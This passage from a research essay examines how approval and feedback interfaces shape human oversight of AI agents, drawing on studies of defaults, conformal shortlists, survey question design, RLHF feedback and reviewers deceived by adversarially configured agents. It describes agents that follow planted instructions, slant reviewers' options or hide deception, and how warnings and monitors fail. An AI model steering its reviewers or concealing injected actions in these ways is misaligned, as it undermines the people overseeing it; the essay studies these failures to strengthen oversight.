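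Writing a justification is a similar burden to typing a number, and usually a larger one. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would overrule an AI's credit recommendations less often if every rejection needed extra documentation, but their experiment tested only corrected values. By the calculation above, requiring a reason only for refusals should lower both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict, because people can write "this looks risky" without checking anything, whereas typing the right emissions figure forces them to check their suspicion.

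Requiring a reason for every answer makes e and a equal, so they cancel out of the formula, but they may not stay equal in practice. A reviewer who approves 97 of every 100 prompts will soon find a phrase such as "looks fine" that works for every approval, while each refusal still needs its own explanation. The imbalance would return, and the employer would have a log full of meaningless reasons. Writing a hundred thoughtful reasons would also take 50 minutes a day, at 30 seconds each.

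Some evidence suggests that people are more careful when they have to answer for their decisions. In a flight-simulation experiment reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people followed faulty automated advice less often when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This suggests that when reviewers must type a reason for a decision, expecting someone to read it may affect them more than typing it. An employer could get part of that effect by telling reviewers that a colleague will ask them about a few randomly chosen decisions each week, regardless of what they decided.

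Designers can also put the extra work on approval. If approving takes a minute of typing and refusing takes one click, the reviewer in the example will probably refuse even when only slightly unsure. This design would be intolerable for routine commands but reasonable before an agent deletes a customer database.

Another remedy is to separate judging from correcting. Beck and colleagues recommend having a second group correct flagged cases, so that the people who look for errors gain nothing by overlooking them. A single person supervising a coding agent could instead judge a batch of proposals first and write the corrections afterwards. Survey designers do something similar when they ask all the screening questions before any follow-ups.

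A field for the corrected value makes a refusal more informative, but requiring reviewers to fill it in discourages them from refusing. It is probably safer to have the refusal take effect with one click and to make the fields that follow optional.

### Defaults and suggested text

Filling in the fields beforehand could reduce the work of correcting, but it introduces a default. Researchers have measured default effects mostly in consumer, environmental and health choices. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would pick an option unprompted, an effect of this size means roughly 75% pick it when it is the default.

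Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing options. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) found an average effect of 0.43 across more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges, which would raise the same 50% to about 67%. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates averages like these. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this, and the estimate fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the 50% to less than 52%.

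The corrected figure averages very different techniques, such as reminders, labels and defaults. Maier and colleagues noted that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't. The figure therefore doesn't show that defaults have no effect, but it is a reason not to expect a shift of 25 percentage points from every prefilled field. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Reviewers are likely to see "report.csv" in a form's attachment field as both, since the agent chose the file and has already attached it.

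AI-written text can have a similar influence even where it isn't strictly a default. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people who wrote a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused, typically for two seconds, a language model suggested a continuation. The researchers had instructed the model to favour one side. They analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 other writers while showing each a replay of their own session.

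Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work. Many writers started judging the model's idea before they had finished forming their own, then elaborated on what they accepted. A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the model had suggested text on it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Some of this link could reflect the writer's influence on the model, because the model based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed.

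The writers didn't notice this influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but the suggestions still set the direction of their writing. Bhat and colleagues used a deliberately slanted model to make the process easier to see. A more neutral assistant might change the content less, but writers would still spend time evaluating its suggestions.

This matters for any review form that drafts the reviewer's comment. Suppose the feedback box for the auditor's email opens with "Recipient confirmed, summary attached." The reviewer can delete the sentence and write anything, just as in an empty box. But the reviewer is now deciding whether the sentence is acceptable instead of asking what might be wrong with the email. If the agent that proposed the email also drafted the comment, and the reviewer leaves it unchanged, the log will contain the agent's opinion under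 the reviewer's name.

### Choosing only from the AI's shortlist

Reviewers can sometimes do better when an AI shortens their list of options, provided that it removes mostly wrong ones. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgments about 1,200 blurred or distorted photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or truck. People working alone identified 76.0% correctly, and the image classifier used to make the shortlists identified 84.8%.

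The software built each shortlist by conformal prediction, a method that controls how often the right answer is included. The method needs a set of examples with known answers, here 120 photographs. The software scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right category, so a high score means that the classifier did badly. To include the right answer about 90% of the time, it takes the 109th lowest of the 120 scores as a cutoff. If that score is 0.85, the shortlist for a new photograph contains every category to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%. A photograph rated 55% bear, 30% dog and 10% cat would get the shortlist "bear, dog".

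Under the strict rule, participants had to choose from the shortlist. Under the lenient rule, they could also pick "Other" and name any of the remaining categories. Accuracy was higher under the strict rule at every setting where the shortlists were useful, even though the lenient rule let participants give the right answer when they saw that the shortlist was wrong.

The lenient rule did worse because participants misjudged when to leave the shortlist. They sometimes found the right category elsewhere when the shortlist lacked it, but more often they left a shortlist that contained it and got the photograph wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives this as the main reason for restricting people's choices, since being free to leave the shortlist helps only people who can tell when they should.

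When the right category was on the list, people also picked it more often if there were fewer wrong ones beside it. A designer therefore has to weigh the risk that a short list omits the right category against the risk that a long one, which almost always includes it, gives people little help in avoiding mistakes.

Under the strict rule, accuracy is the share of shortlists that contain the right answer multiplied by how often people pick it when it is there. The next table uses this formula to show how often they would have to pick it in those cases to beat the experiment's two benchmarks. The table excludes empty shortlists, for which participants could choose from all 16 categories.

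| Shortlists containing the right answer | Success needed to beat people alone (76.0%) | Success needed to beat the classifier (84.8%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| 95% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 95.0% | impossible |

If only three shortlists in four contained the right answer, even a reviewer who always picked it when it was listed would do worse than people without any help. The benefit therefore depends on the AI ruling out most options but keeping the right one. The designer has to check this on cases like those the reviewers will see, because a shortlist that works for clear photographs may fail for blurred ones.

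Even a well-tuned shortlist makes some people fail where they would have succeeded alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. If shortlists omit the right answer in 50 of 1,000 cases, and an unaided person would have got 20 of those right, the harm is 2%, even if the shortlists raise accuracy overall. In data from two studies with the same kind of photographs, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the most accurate settings.

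A designer can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system, from cases that people have already judged on their own. The designer counts the cases in which the person was right but the shortlist would have left out their answer. If there are k such cases among n, the method guarantees an average harm of at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 120 test cases, a 1% limit on harm allows no such cases and a 5% limit allows up to five. The guarantee assumes that removing wrong options never makes a person miss the right one, which nobody can verify directly. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, but it often leaves a wide range of possible harm.

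The same research group later applied the idea to a series of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one tile. An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only tiles that scored close enough to the best one. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how close the score had to be. At 0, only the highest-scoring tile was available, apart from some random variation, and at 1 the player could choose any burning tile.

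The best results came at a setting of about 0.1, which let players choose only tiles that the AI rated nearly as highly as the top-rated tile. These players lost fewer tiles to fire and did 29.65% better overall than people without help, and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The AI was much better at the game than unaided people, so most of the gain came from preventing human mistakes, and people added little beyond that.

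A restriction like this carries some risk for agent approvals. The photograph classifier and the firefighting agent were both designed to get the right answer, and the researchers could measure how well they did. But an agent that builds the shortlist for its own proposals is the agenda setter from the theory of menus, and a planted instruction could make it leave out the option the reviewer needs. A guarantee based on 120 past cases also no longer holds once someone is deliberately producing unusual cases.

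The reviewer may also know something that the AI doesn't. In the photograph experiment, the people and the classifier looked at the same distorted image, but the person reviewing the auditor's email may remember a phone call in which the auditor said that last year's totals would do. A shortlist based on the agent's files would not include the option of using last year's totals. For consequential actions, it seems sensible to keep "deny" on every menu and use shortlists for choices between acceptable alternatives, such as which of three suitable folders should hold a report.

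### Freedom to adjust the AI's answer

A designer can let people change the AI's answer as they like instead of narrowing the choice. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and summarize the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could choose to get help from a statistical model's estimates or from other people's. The researchers matched the two sets of estimates to be almost identical and told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

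When the students had to accept the estimate as it stood, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they also felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less. Good oversight would have meant large changes to the worst estimates and few changes to the others. The students also adjusted the model's estimates less often than the almost identical human ones.

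People who mostly adjust nearly correct estimates will lower accuracy unless they have information that the model lacks. Suppose an estimate is 3 percentiles too high and someone moves it by 10 in a random direction. It ends up 7 or 13 percentiles off, so the average error rises from 3 to 10. If the estimate is 30 percentiles too high, the same random move leaves it 20 or 40 off, and the average error stays at 30.

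The students had only the short profiles to go on, but many reviewers of an agent's work know much more. Someone who opens report.csv and sees raw rows has evidence for replacing the file. Sele and Chugunova also expect the result to depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is and whether they can examine the information it used. Edit fields should therefore help most where the screen shows evidence the agent ignored or misread. When the reviewer has only a hunch, an edit is likely to do more harm than good, and asking for more information would be better.

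The increase in use is also a mixed result. An employer may welcome it if the model predicts better than the people using it, since even after some harmful adjustments its predictions could still be more accurate than theirs would have been alone. But being allowed to adjust predictions can also make people comfortable with a system they don't control. Similarly, the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt in charge because they could have changed the text.

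When an agent writes a plan before acting, users can also adjust the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use a language-model agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The researchers varied how much users took part in planning, where they could change the agent's steps, and in execution, where they could intervene as the agent carried out those steps. The agent worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But users easily misjudged how far to trust the agent when its plan merely looked plausible.

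A reviewer who edits a plan also has to judge the agent's proposed steps before there are any results to inspect. In the invoice job, the plan might read "reconcile invoices, prepare summary, email auditor", which needs no correction. The mistake appears only when the agent attaches the wrong file, so even a reviewer who edited the plan carefully would still have to check the email.

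## Experiments comparing free-form feedback with fixed options

A reviewer who opens report.csv and finds raw rows still has to tell the agent what is wrong, by picking a reason from a list or writing one. Survey researchers have tested this choice more directly than AI researchers have. They ask one group a question with a list of answers, ask a comparable group the same question without the list, and compare the results.

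### Listed answers and unprompted ones

In a 1979 paper, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported asking people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from five answers on a card, and the other answered in their own words, which the researchers sorted into categories. The figures below come from Kalton and Schuman's *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982).

| Answer | With the list | In their own words |
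| --- | --- | --- |
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

The list nearly tripled the share of people who said they wanted accomplishment and made advancement look almost ten times as popular. It also hid answers that many people would have given without it, such as liking the job (17.0%), pleasant work (15.4%) and good working conditions (14.9%).

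The original list may have been poor, so Schuman and Presser rewrote it using the answers people had given without a list and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of the free-form answers, and the group that chose from the list still differed from the group that answered freely on the categories they had in common.

Listed options still influence people's answers when they can give an answer outside the list. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 58% chose the economy when it was one of five listed options, although they could also volunteer another issue. Only 35% named the economy when there was no list. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott similarly reported in *Science* in 1987 that many people chose listed answers that few gave unprompted, even when they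 could name something else.

It is hard to tell which version is more accurate, because an opinion usually has no outside record to compare it with. Kalton and Schuman point out that these experiments test whether two versions of a question agree, not which is right. A list might remind people of a concern they forgot to mention, or it might lead them to choose an answer that doesn't reflect their views. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that unprompted answers reflect people's important concerns on balance. Schuman and Presser, however, had indirect evidence that a well-designed list sometimes classifies people more accurately.

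Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* that listed options can change what people focus on. A list of objections on a review form could therefore help or hurt reviewers. An option such as "Attachment contains data outside the request" might remind a reviewer to open the attachment, while a list that covers only tone, length and recipient would draw attention away from it. Unlike a pollster, the form's designer can find out which list works better by planting requests with known faults.

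*Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample, found that how much people seem to know depends more on the number and difficulty of the answer options than on whether options are given at all. A review form that lists one plausible objection and four implausible ones could likewise make reviewers seem to have diagnosed the fault themselves.

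### When the AI drafts the list

An agent that writes the reviewer's options is an agenda setter, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Voters in that model know what they want, so they notice when the options leave it out. The survey results suggest that real reviewers may not notice. Suppose the agent with the auditor's email offers "wrong recipient", "too informal", "send later" and "other". Many reviewers would probably pick one of the first three, so the log could record a complaint about tone from a reviewer who, given an empty text box, might have complained about the data.

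This can happen without any deception. An agent that has mistaken the raw rows for a summary has no reason to list "raw data attached" as a possible problem. The options it offers will tend to cover mistakes it already suspects, but reviewers are most useful for catching the ones it doesn't.

Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, recalls dealing with a similar conflict of interest. A medical research society wanted a survey of public support for using pound animals in research, and would have used the results to influence legislation. Schuman agreed to run it only if an opponent of the practice helped write the questionnaire. The two sides agreed on most of the wording. In the two cases where they couldn't, he gave each version to a random part of the sample, and in one case the wording clearly changed the result.

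For an agent's menu, the opponent might be a colleague responsible for data protection, or a separate model given the user's restriction but not the vendor's note. Negotiating over every prompt would be far too slow, but negotiating a standing list of objections that thousands of prompts share would be practical.

The list also affects what an employer can learn from the log. In 1987, Schuman and Scott concluded that survey questions can't measure preferences in absolute terms, and that researchers should rely on changes over time and differences between groups. On this view, a rise in "wrong recipient" from 5% to 15% of refusals after a software update is informative, even though neither figure shows how common the problem is. But nobody can make that comparison if the agent writes new options for every prompt.

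Moore (2012), in *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)*, objects that people who commission polls need a current figure, and that some questions give a more realistic one than others. He quotes the survey researcher Eleanor Singer, who argued that a trend is still tied to the question behind it. Schuman and Presser's own data give her doubts some support. When people chose from the list, men seemed to value pay and advancement more than women did, but the difference disappeared when people answered in their own words.

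### Missing options and leading questions

Fixed options can also lead people to state opinions they don't have. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which 30% of people gave a view on proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of. That share fell to 10% or less when the question included a "no opinion" option.

Moore gives a recent example from two polls about new bicycle lanes in New York. In one, respondents were asked whether the lanes were good because cycling is greener and healthier, or bad because they leave less room for cars. In that poll, 59% were in favour, 35% were against and 7% had no opinion. The other used a neutral question, offered "no opinion" as an answer and measured how strongly people felt. There, 23% were in favour, 21% were against and 56% had no meaningful opinion. The polls differed in several ways, so the "no opinion" option may account for only part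 of the difference.

An approve-or-deny prompt has no option for uncertainty, so a reviewer who can't tell what report.csv contains has to guess, and the log records the guess as a judgment. A third button, "I can't tell from this screen", would separate guesses from judgments and show the designer which prompts need more information. The action would have to wait until someone looked further, and some reviewers would use the button to avoid thinking, much as Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their standing rules.

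The direction of a question also affects the answers. In another experiment that Kalton and Schuman report, some people read that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, and 59.6% agreed. Others read the reverse, and only 43.2% disagreed. The two figures should match, so some people must have been agreeing with whatever they read. Reviewers might do the same when asked "Does this email follow your instructions?" If so, asking "Does this email break your instructions?" would lead them to refuse more emails, raising both the catch rate and the false refusal rate.

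Splitting a question into steps brings its own bias. Kalton and Schuman cite a telephone survey that asked people whether their family income was above each of a series of amounts. When the interviewer started at $5,000 and went up until the person said no, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more. When the interviewer started at $25,000 and went down until the person said yes, 63.7% did. People seem to have ended the sequence early in both cases. An agent that starts by asking to share all ten columns and works down could therefore get approval for more data than one that starts with a single column and works up, even if the reviewer's preferences are the same.

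### Comparing, rating and marking

Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same choice of format. Most of the experiments below study people judging or improving what a model has written, where reviewers usually have more time and mistakes do less harm than when they approve an agent's actions. None compares a menu, a structured form and free text for approving such actions.

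The most common formats are ratings, where people score each answer, and rankings, where they say which of two is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) showed that the answer that wins the comparison doesn't always have the higher rating. For one pair of answers, people doing the ranking preferred the second because it was denser and found the first dull, but the ratings didn't match. The paper attributes such conflicts to systematic differences in what people look for when rating and when ranking. In written explanations, people who ranked described the differences between the answers in more detail, though a ranking doesn't record how large those differences are.

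Comparisons may produce more agreement between people than direct ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged captions either by rating them directly or by comparing them. They agreed more when comparing, and described it as more natural and less ambiguous. Comparing wasn't significantly faster than rating, which took about 10 seconds. Much of that time went on reading the caption, which comparing also requires.

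Agreement among reviewers is useful only if they are asked the right question. They might all prefer the same version of the auditor's email even though both versions contain the raw rows.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested a feedback method closer to a structured form. Four people read pairs of long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. They marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each mark, with the option to add a comment. They then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

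The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. The marks added only 9% because most of the work was reading a hard question and two long answers. The same 36 seconds would more than triple the time for a short approval prompt, which took a median of 16.3 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Detailed forms therefore add proportionally less time when the reviewer already has a lot to read.

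People agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they hardly ever marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't see this as a conflict, because nobody had to mark every fault, and a person might well have endorsed someone else's mark. So an unmarked passage on a review form doesn't mean that the reviewer approved of it.

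To turn the marks into training data, the researchers had the model rewrite its own answer one disliked passage at a time. They then trained versions of the model to prefer the rewritten text to the earlier text. Human judges compared the resulting models' answers to new questions, and the researchers converted these judgments into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players.

| Feedback used to train the model | Elo score |
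| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Rewrite of the first disliked passage only | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and the row for simple choices means the better model should win about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from barely over 50% to about 81% of comparisons, so the benefit could be small. The benefit depends on the rewriting as well as the marks, because the model had to turn each complaint into better text. CH-Wang and colleagues don't know whether the method would improve today's leading models.

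Much of the form's usefulness probably comes from how the researchers built it. In a pilot study, three people marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers grouped those explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, which became the tick boxes. Schuman and Presser had rewritten their list of job preferences in much the same way.

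### Comments that someone has to interpret

A written comment can describe a fault missing from a fixed list of options, but it helps only if the person or model that receives it acts on it correctly. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person commented on a model's answer, the model wrote several revisions, and software picked the one that best followed the comment. The researchers then trained the model on the chosen revisions.

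*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) first tested whether models could follow a comment at all. Each model received a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and an instruction to remove up to three of them. The largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the next largest 8.7%, and the two smallest about 1%. The paper therefore used only the largest models for its other experiments. These models are long out of date, but the instruction they failed to follow was also much clearer than most review comments. Even a very capable agent could misinterpret a comment like "This isn't what I asked for" in several ways.

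People misread or ignore comments too. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments on models' answers, and a separate group edited the answers to follow them. Early on, editors often made the changes they personally thought were needed instead. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors deleted text because it takes less effort than writing it.

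A model trained on the good edits often returned the original answer unchanged. Human editors keep most of an answer, so a model can match most of their text by copying. The researchers responded by also training the model to prefer good edits over bad or missing ones. An agent could fail similarly by acknowledging a reviewer's comment and then proposing the same email again.

Software can catch some of these failures. CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much text had changed at each step and discarded sequences that changed several places at once. An approval screen could compare the agent's new proposal with the old one and highlight every difference. A reviewer who had asked for a file of totals would see whether the attachment was still the same, or whether the agent had also changed the recipient.

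Writing a comment takes much longer than clicking an option. The comments in Wang and colleagues' data averaged 438 characters, or about 80 words, which would take two minutes to type at 40 words a minute. The average was 519 characters for code tasks and 339 for tasks in languages other than English. The researchers think the tasks in other languages were simpler and left less to criticize. But annotators had to write every comment in English, so some may also have been less comfortable explaining themselves.

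Differences in writing skill might matter less than one would fear. Geer (1988) found in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* that almost everyone answered open questions in the surveys he studied. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to express a view. But answering a survey question is easier than explaining a fault well enough for an agent to fix it.

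People also leave a lot out of written feedback. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared four sources of feedback on websites that AI models had built. Written human feedback produced the fewest criticisms and generally the smallest revisions. Criticisms inferred from how people used a site were also few, at 3.1 to 4.0 per site, but they led one model to add 365 lines of code, compared with 188 for written feedback. More code doesn't necessarily make a better website. The sources also concentrated on different faults, with written comments focusing most on filters and sorting, and people's behaviour pointing most often to problems with search.

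Even a clear comment may not give the real reason for a decision. Haaland and colleagues discuss the old criticism that people explain their choices afterwards with whatever sounds reasonable, although they cite evidence that people can often describe important parts of their reasoning. A reviewer who refused the auditor's email on a hunch might write "wrong format" because the form required a comment, and an agent that took this literally would send the same rows as a PDF.

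Follow-up questions could help with both vague and misleading comments. Haaland and colleagues describe survey interviews in which an AI asks people to clarify or expand on their answers. These interviews produce more depth than a single text box. An agent could similarly ask, "Should I replace the file, or not send anything?" The reviewer could answer in a few seconds, but the agent would again be choosing the options.

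The way Wang and colleagues handled disagreement would be dangerous in oversight. They collected three to five comments on each answer and kept the three whose overall verdicts agreed most, because outliers in their early data tended to be mistaken. That is sensible for judging how helpful an answer is. But if four reviewers approve the auditor's email and a fifth rejects it after opening the attachment, this method would discard the only correct verdict.

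### A menu with a comment box

Adding an optional comment box to a menu lets reviewers explain their choice while keeping the menu's speed. Wang and colleagues combined the choice and the comment in a single answer by having every comment open with a fixed phrase that rated the response on a five-step scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. Software can sort the comments by their opening words, and people can explain their rating in the rest. The comment was a compulsory part of a paid task, though, and reviewers often skip comments when they are optional.

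Surveys give a rough idea of how often people skip free-form questions. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from more than 40 online surveys between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of people skipped an open question, compared with 1–2% for a question with listed answers. The rate for open questions ranged from 3%, when Democrats were asked to name their preferred presidential candidate, to 52%, when people were asked whether any other measures would do a lot to reduce racial inequality.

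The 52% figure is probably the better guide to a box labelled "Any other comments?", because the question behind it also asked for something further that people may not have thought about. If reviewers refuse 3% of 1,000 prompts, as Claude Code users do, and comment on 48% of those refusals, the developer gets about 14 comments. At the average survey rate, it would be about 25. Reviewers with a queue of prompts may write fewer comments than people who have set aside time for a survey, although someone annoyed by a bad proposal has more reason to write.

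An empty box is also ambiguous, since some of the 52% may have had nothing to add. Those who do write may not be typical. *Open-Ended Survey Questions* (2014), a study of arts graduates, found that some groups were more likely than others to answer open questions. It suggested that this may be because some people lack time and because negative views tend to prompt comments.

In Pew's results, the strongest predictor of whether people skipped a question was how much thought it needed. The median skip rate for questions needing moderate thought was twice the rate for easy ones, and for those needing heavy thought it was three times the rate. People also skipped more on phones than on computers, and less when one word was enough. So after a reviewer ticks "wrong attachment", the form could ask "Which file should it be?" instead of inviting general comments. This would probably get more answers,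 but it would miss the reviewer's real concern if that was the vendor's note.

Another solution is the "random probe", which Schuman proposed in 1966 and Singer and Couper (2017) describe in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*. A randomly chosen subset of the people who answer a closed question also explain their answer. Because the subset is random, its explanations can represent everyone's. Singer and Couper used open follow-ups when they asked people whether researchers could use the technical data that an online survey records. The researchers had promised not to track anyone's browsing, but many respondents said they feared someone would tamper with their computer, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't have revealed.

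For agent approvals, a developer could ask reviewers for a one-sentence reason after a random 1 in 20 decisions. At 30 seconds each, the 50 explanations per 1,000 prompts would take 25 minutes. They would show what the approvals meant. For example, several reviewers might admit that they hadn't opened the file. Sampling approvals and refusals at the same rate avoids making refusal more work than approval, which was the problem with required corrections. But with a 3% refusal rate, only one or two of the 50 explanations would be about refusals, so the developer would need many thousands of prompts to learn much about those.

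Comments can also improve the options given to later reviewers. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy built a survey website where people choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own. The *Wiki surveys* section of *Bit by Bit* describes how the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask how to make the city greener, starting with a list of 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people made 31,893 responses and suggested 464 new ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

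This result shows that the original list left out most of what people ended up liking best, even though the city had drawn it up after earlier consultation. It doesn't prove that the participants' ideas were better on average. If the Mayor's Office accepted most of the participants' ideas, they made up around 95% of the pool, and chance alone would have put nine or ten in the top ten.

The Mayor's Office had to approve each new idea before others could vote on it, and a review menu needs the same approval step. If several reviewers write that an attachment contains more than the user allowed, the designer can add that objection to the menu in the designer's own words. Later reviewers can then select it with one click, without passing on any planted text.

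## Experiments in which the reviewer is deceived

A menu of well-chosen objections helps only reviewers who realize there is something to object to. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may hide this from them, and a web page or a written explanation can mislead them too. Several research groups have deceived people to see how often they notice.

### Three kinds of warning

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with AI agents that the researchers had secretly turned against them. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as preparing cover letters, comparing travel options or answering email, and all nine involved a deception. Of the participants, 87% used language models frequently or every day.

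Each participant got one of three kinds of warning. The static notice appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder put a small icon and a warning beside every answer from the agent. The interrupting alert opened a dialog when the agent produced something suspicious, which people had to acknowledge before continuing. The researchers later asked whether anything in each task had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

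| | Static notice | Persistent reminder | Interrupting alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 183 | 60 | 60 |
| Task attempts | 549 | 180 | 180 |
| Attempts in which people noticed something | 47 (8.6%) | 36 (20.0%) | 45 (25.0%) |

Li and colleagues sometimes describe these percentages as shares of participants, but the counts fit only if they are shares of task attempts, with three attempts per person. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

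The alert may be no better than the reminder. Even if all attempts were independent, the 5-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. Both did clearly better than the static notice, which only 24% of people remembered seeing. But Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to groups of 101, 103 and 99, while their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If they didn't form the larger group at random, part of its low score could come from who was in it.

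The experiment also had no honest agents for comparison. People who keep seeing warnings may answer "unsure" more often without getting better at telling deception from normal work. The share of attempts in which people correctly described what had gone wrong is harder to inflate this way. It rose from 2.7% with the static notice (about 15 attempts) to 17.2% with the alert (about 31). At one point Li and colleagues present these two figures as rates of noticing, which makes the static notice look three times worse than it was.

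These figures are probably higher than the share of deceptions that people stopped, because someone who answered "unsure" afterwards may still have accepted the agent's work.

### When an alert helps

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The rate of noticing rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since people can quickly look over a letter or a search result but need to do much more work to check an itinerary or whether an email is genuine.

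With about 20 people per task in the alert group, 15% is only three people, and the tasks differed in other ways too. The explanation is still plausible. If one alert in ten is right and each check takes 10 seconds, a reviewer spends less than two minutes for every deception found. If each check takes 10 minutes, they spend an hour and 40 minutes, and most people would start dismissing the alerts.

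An alert should therefore make checking easy. If the alert on the auditor's email were "This action may be risky", the reviewer would have to go back through the whole invoice job. The reviewer could check "The attachment has 412 rows, and the instruction was 'summary totals only'" in a few seconds if the file were open beside the alert.

People who missed the deception often reported trusting AI more after the experiment, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues think people took the warnings as a sign that the system was trustworthy.

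Overconfidence could add to this effect. Suppose an alert leads a reviewer to put the chance of a problem at 20%, and they find nothing when they look. Their estimate should fall to about 2% if they would spot 90% of problems, but only to about 18% if they would spot 15%. A reviewer who overrates their own checking will be reassured by a search that had little chance of finding anything. About 75% of the participants had said beforehand that they felt confident of spotting problems with AI, but their confidence didn't predict whether they noticed any.

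Technical expertise didn't help either. With the static notice, people with advanced technical experience noticed something in 6.8% of attempts and everyone else in 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox, although a gap of that size could easily be chance. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that even when nobody was deceiving them, users were often unaware of their own lapses in overseeing agents.

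### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Sometimes the deception comes from the website rather than the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people do eight web tasks alone and oversee another eight done by Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent. Each page contained a "dark pattern", a design that steers visitors towards something they may not want, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Overseers watched a recording of the agent. Letting it play counted as approval and skipping the task as disagreement, so in effect they had two options.

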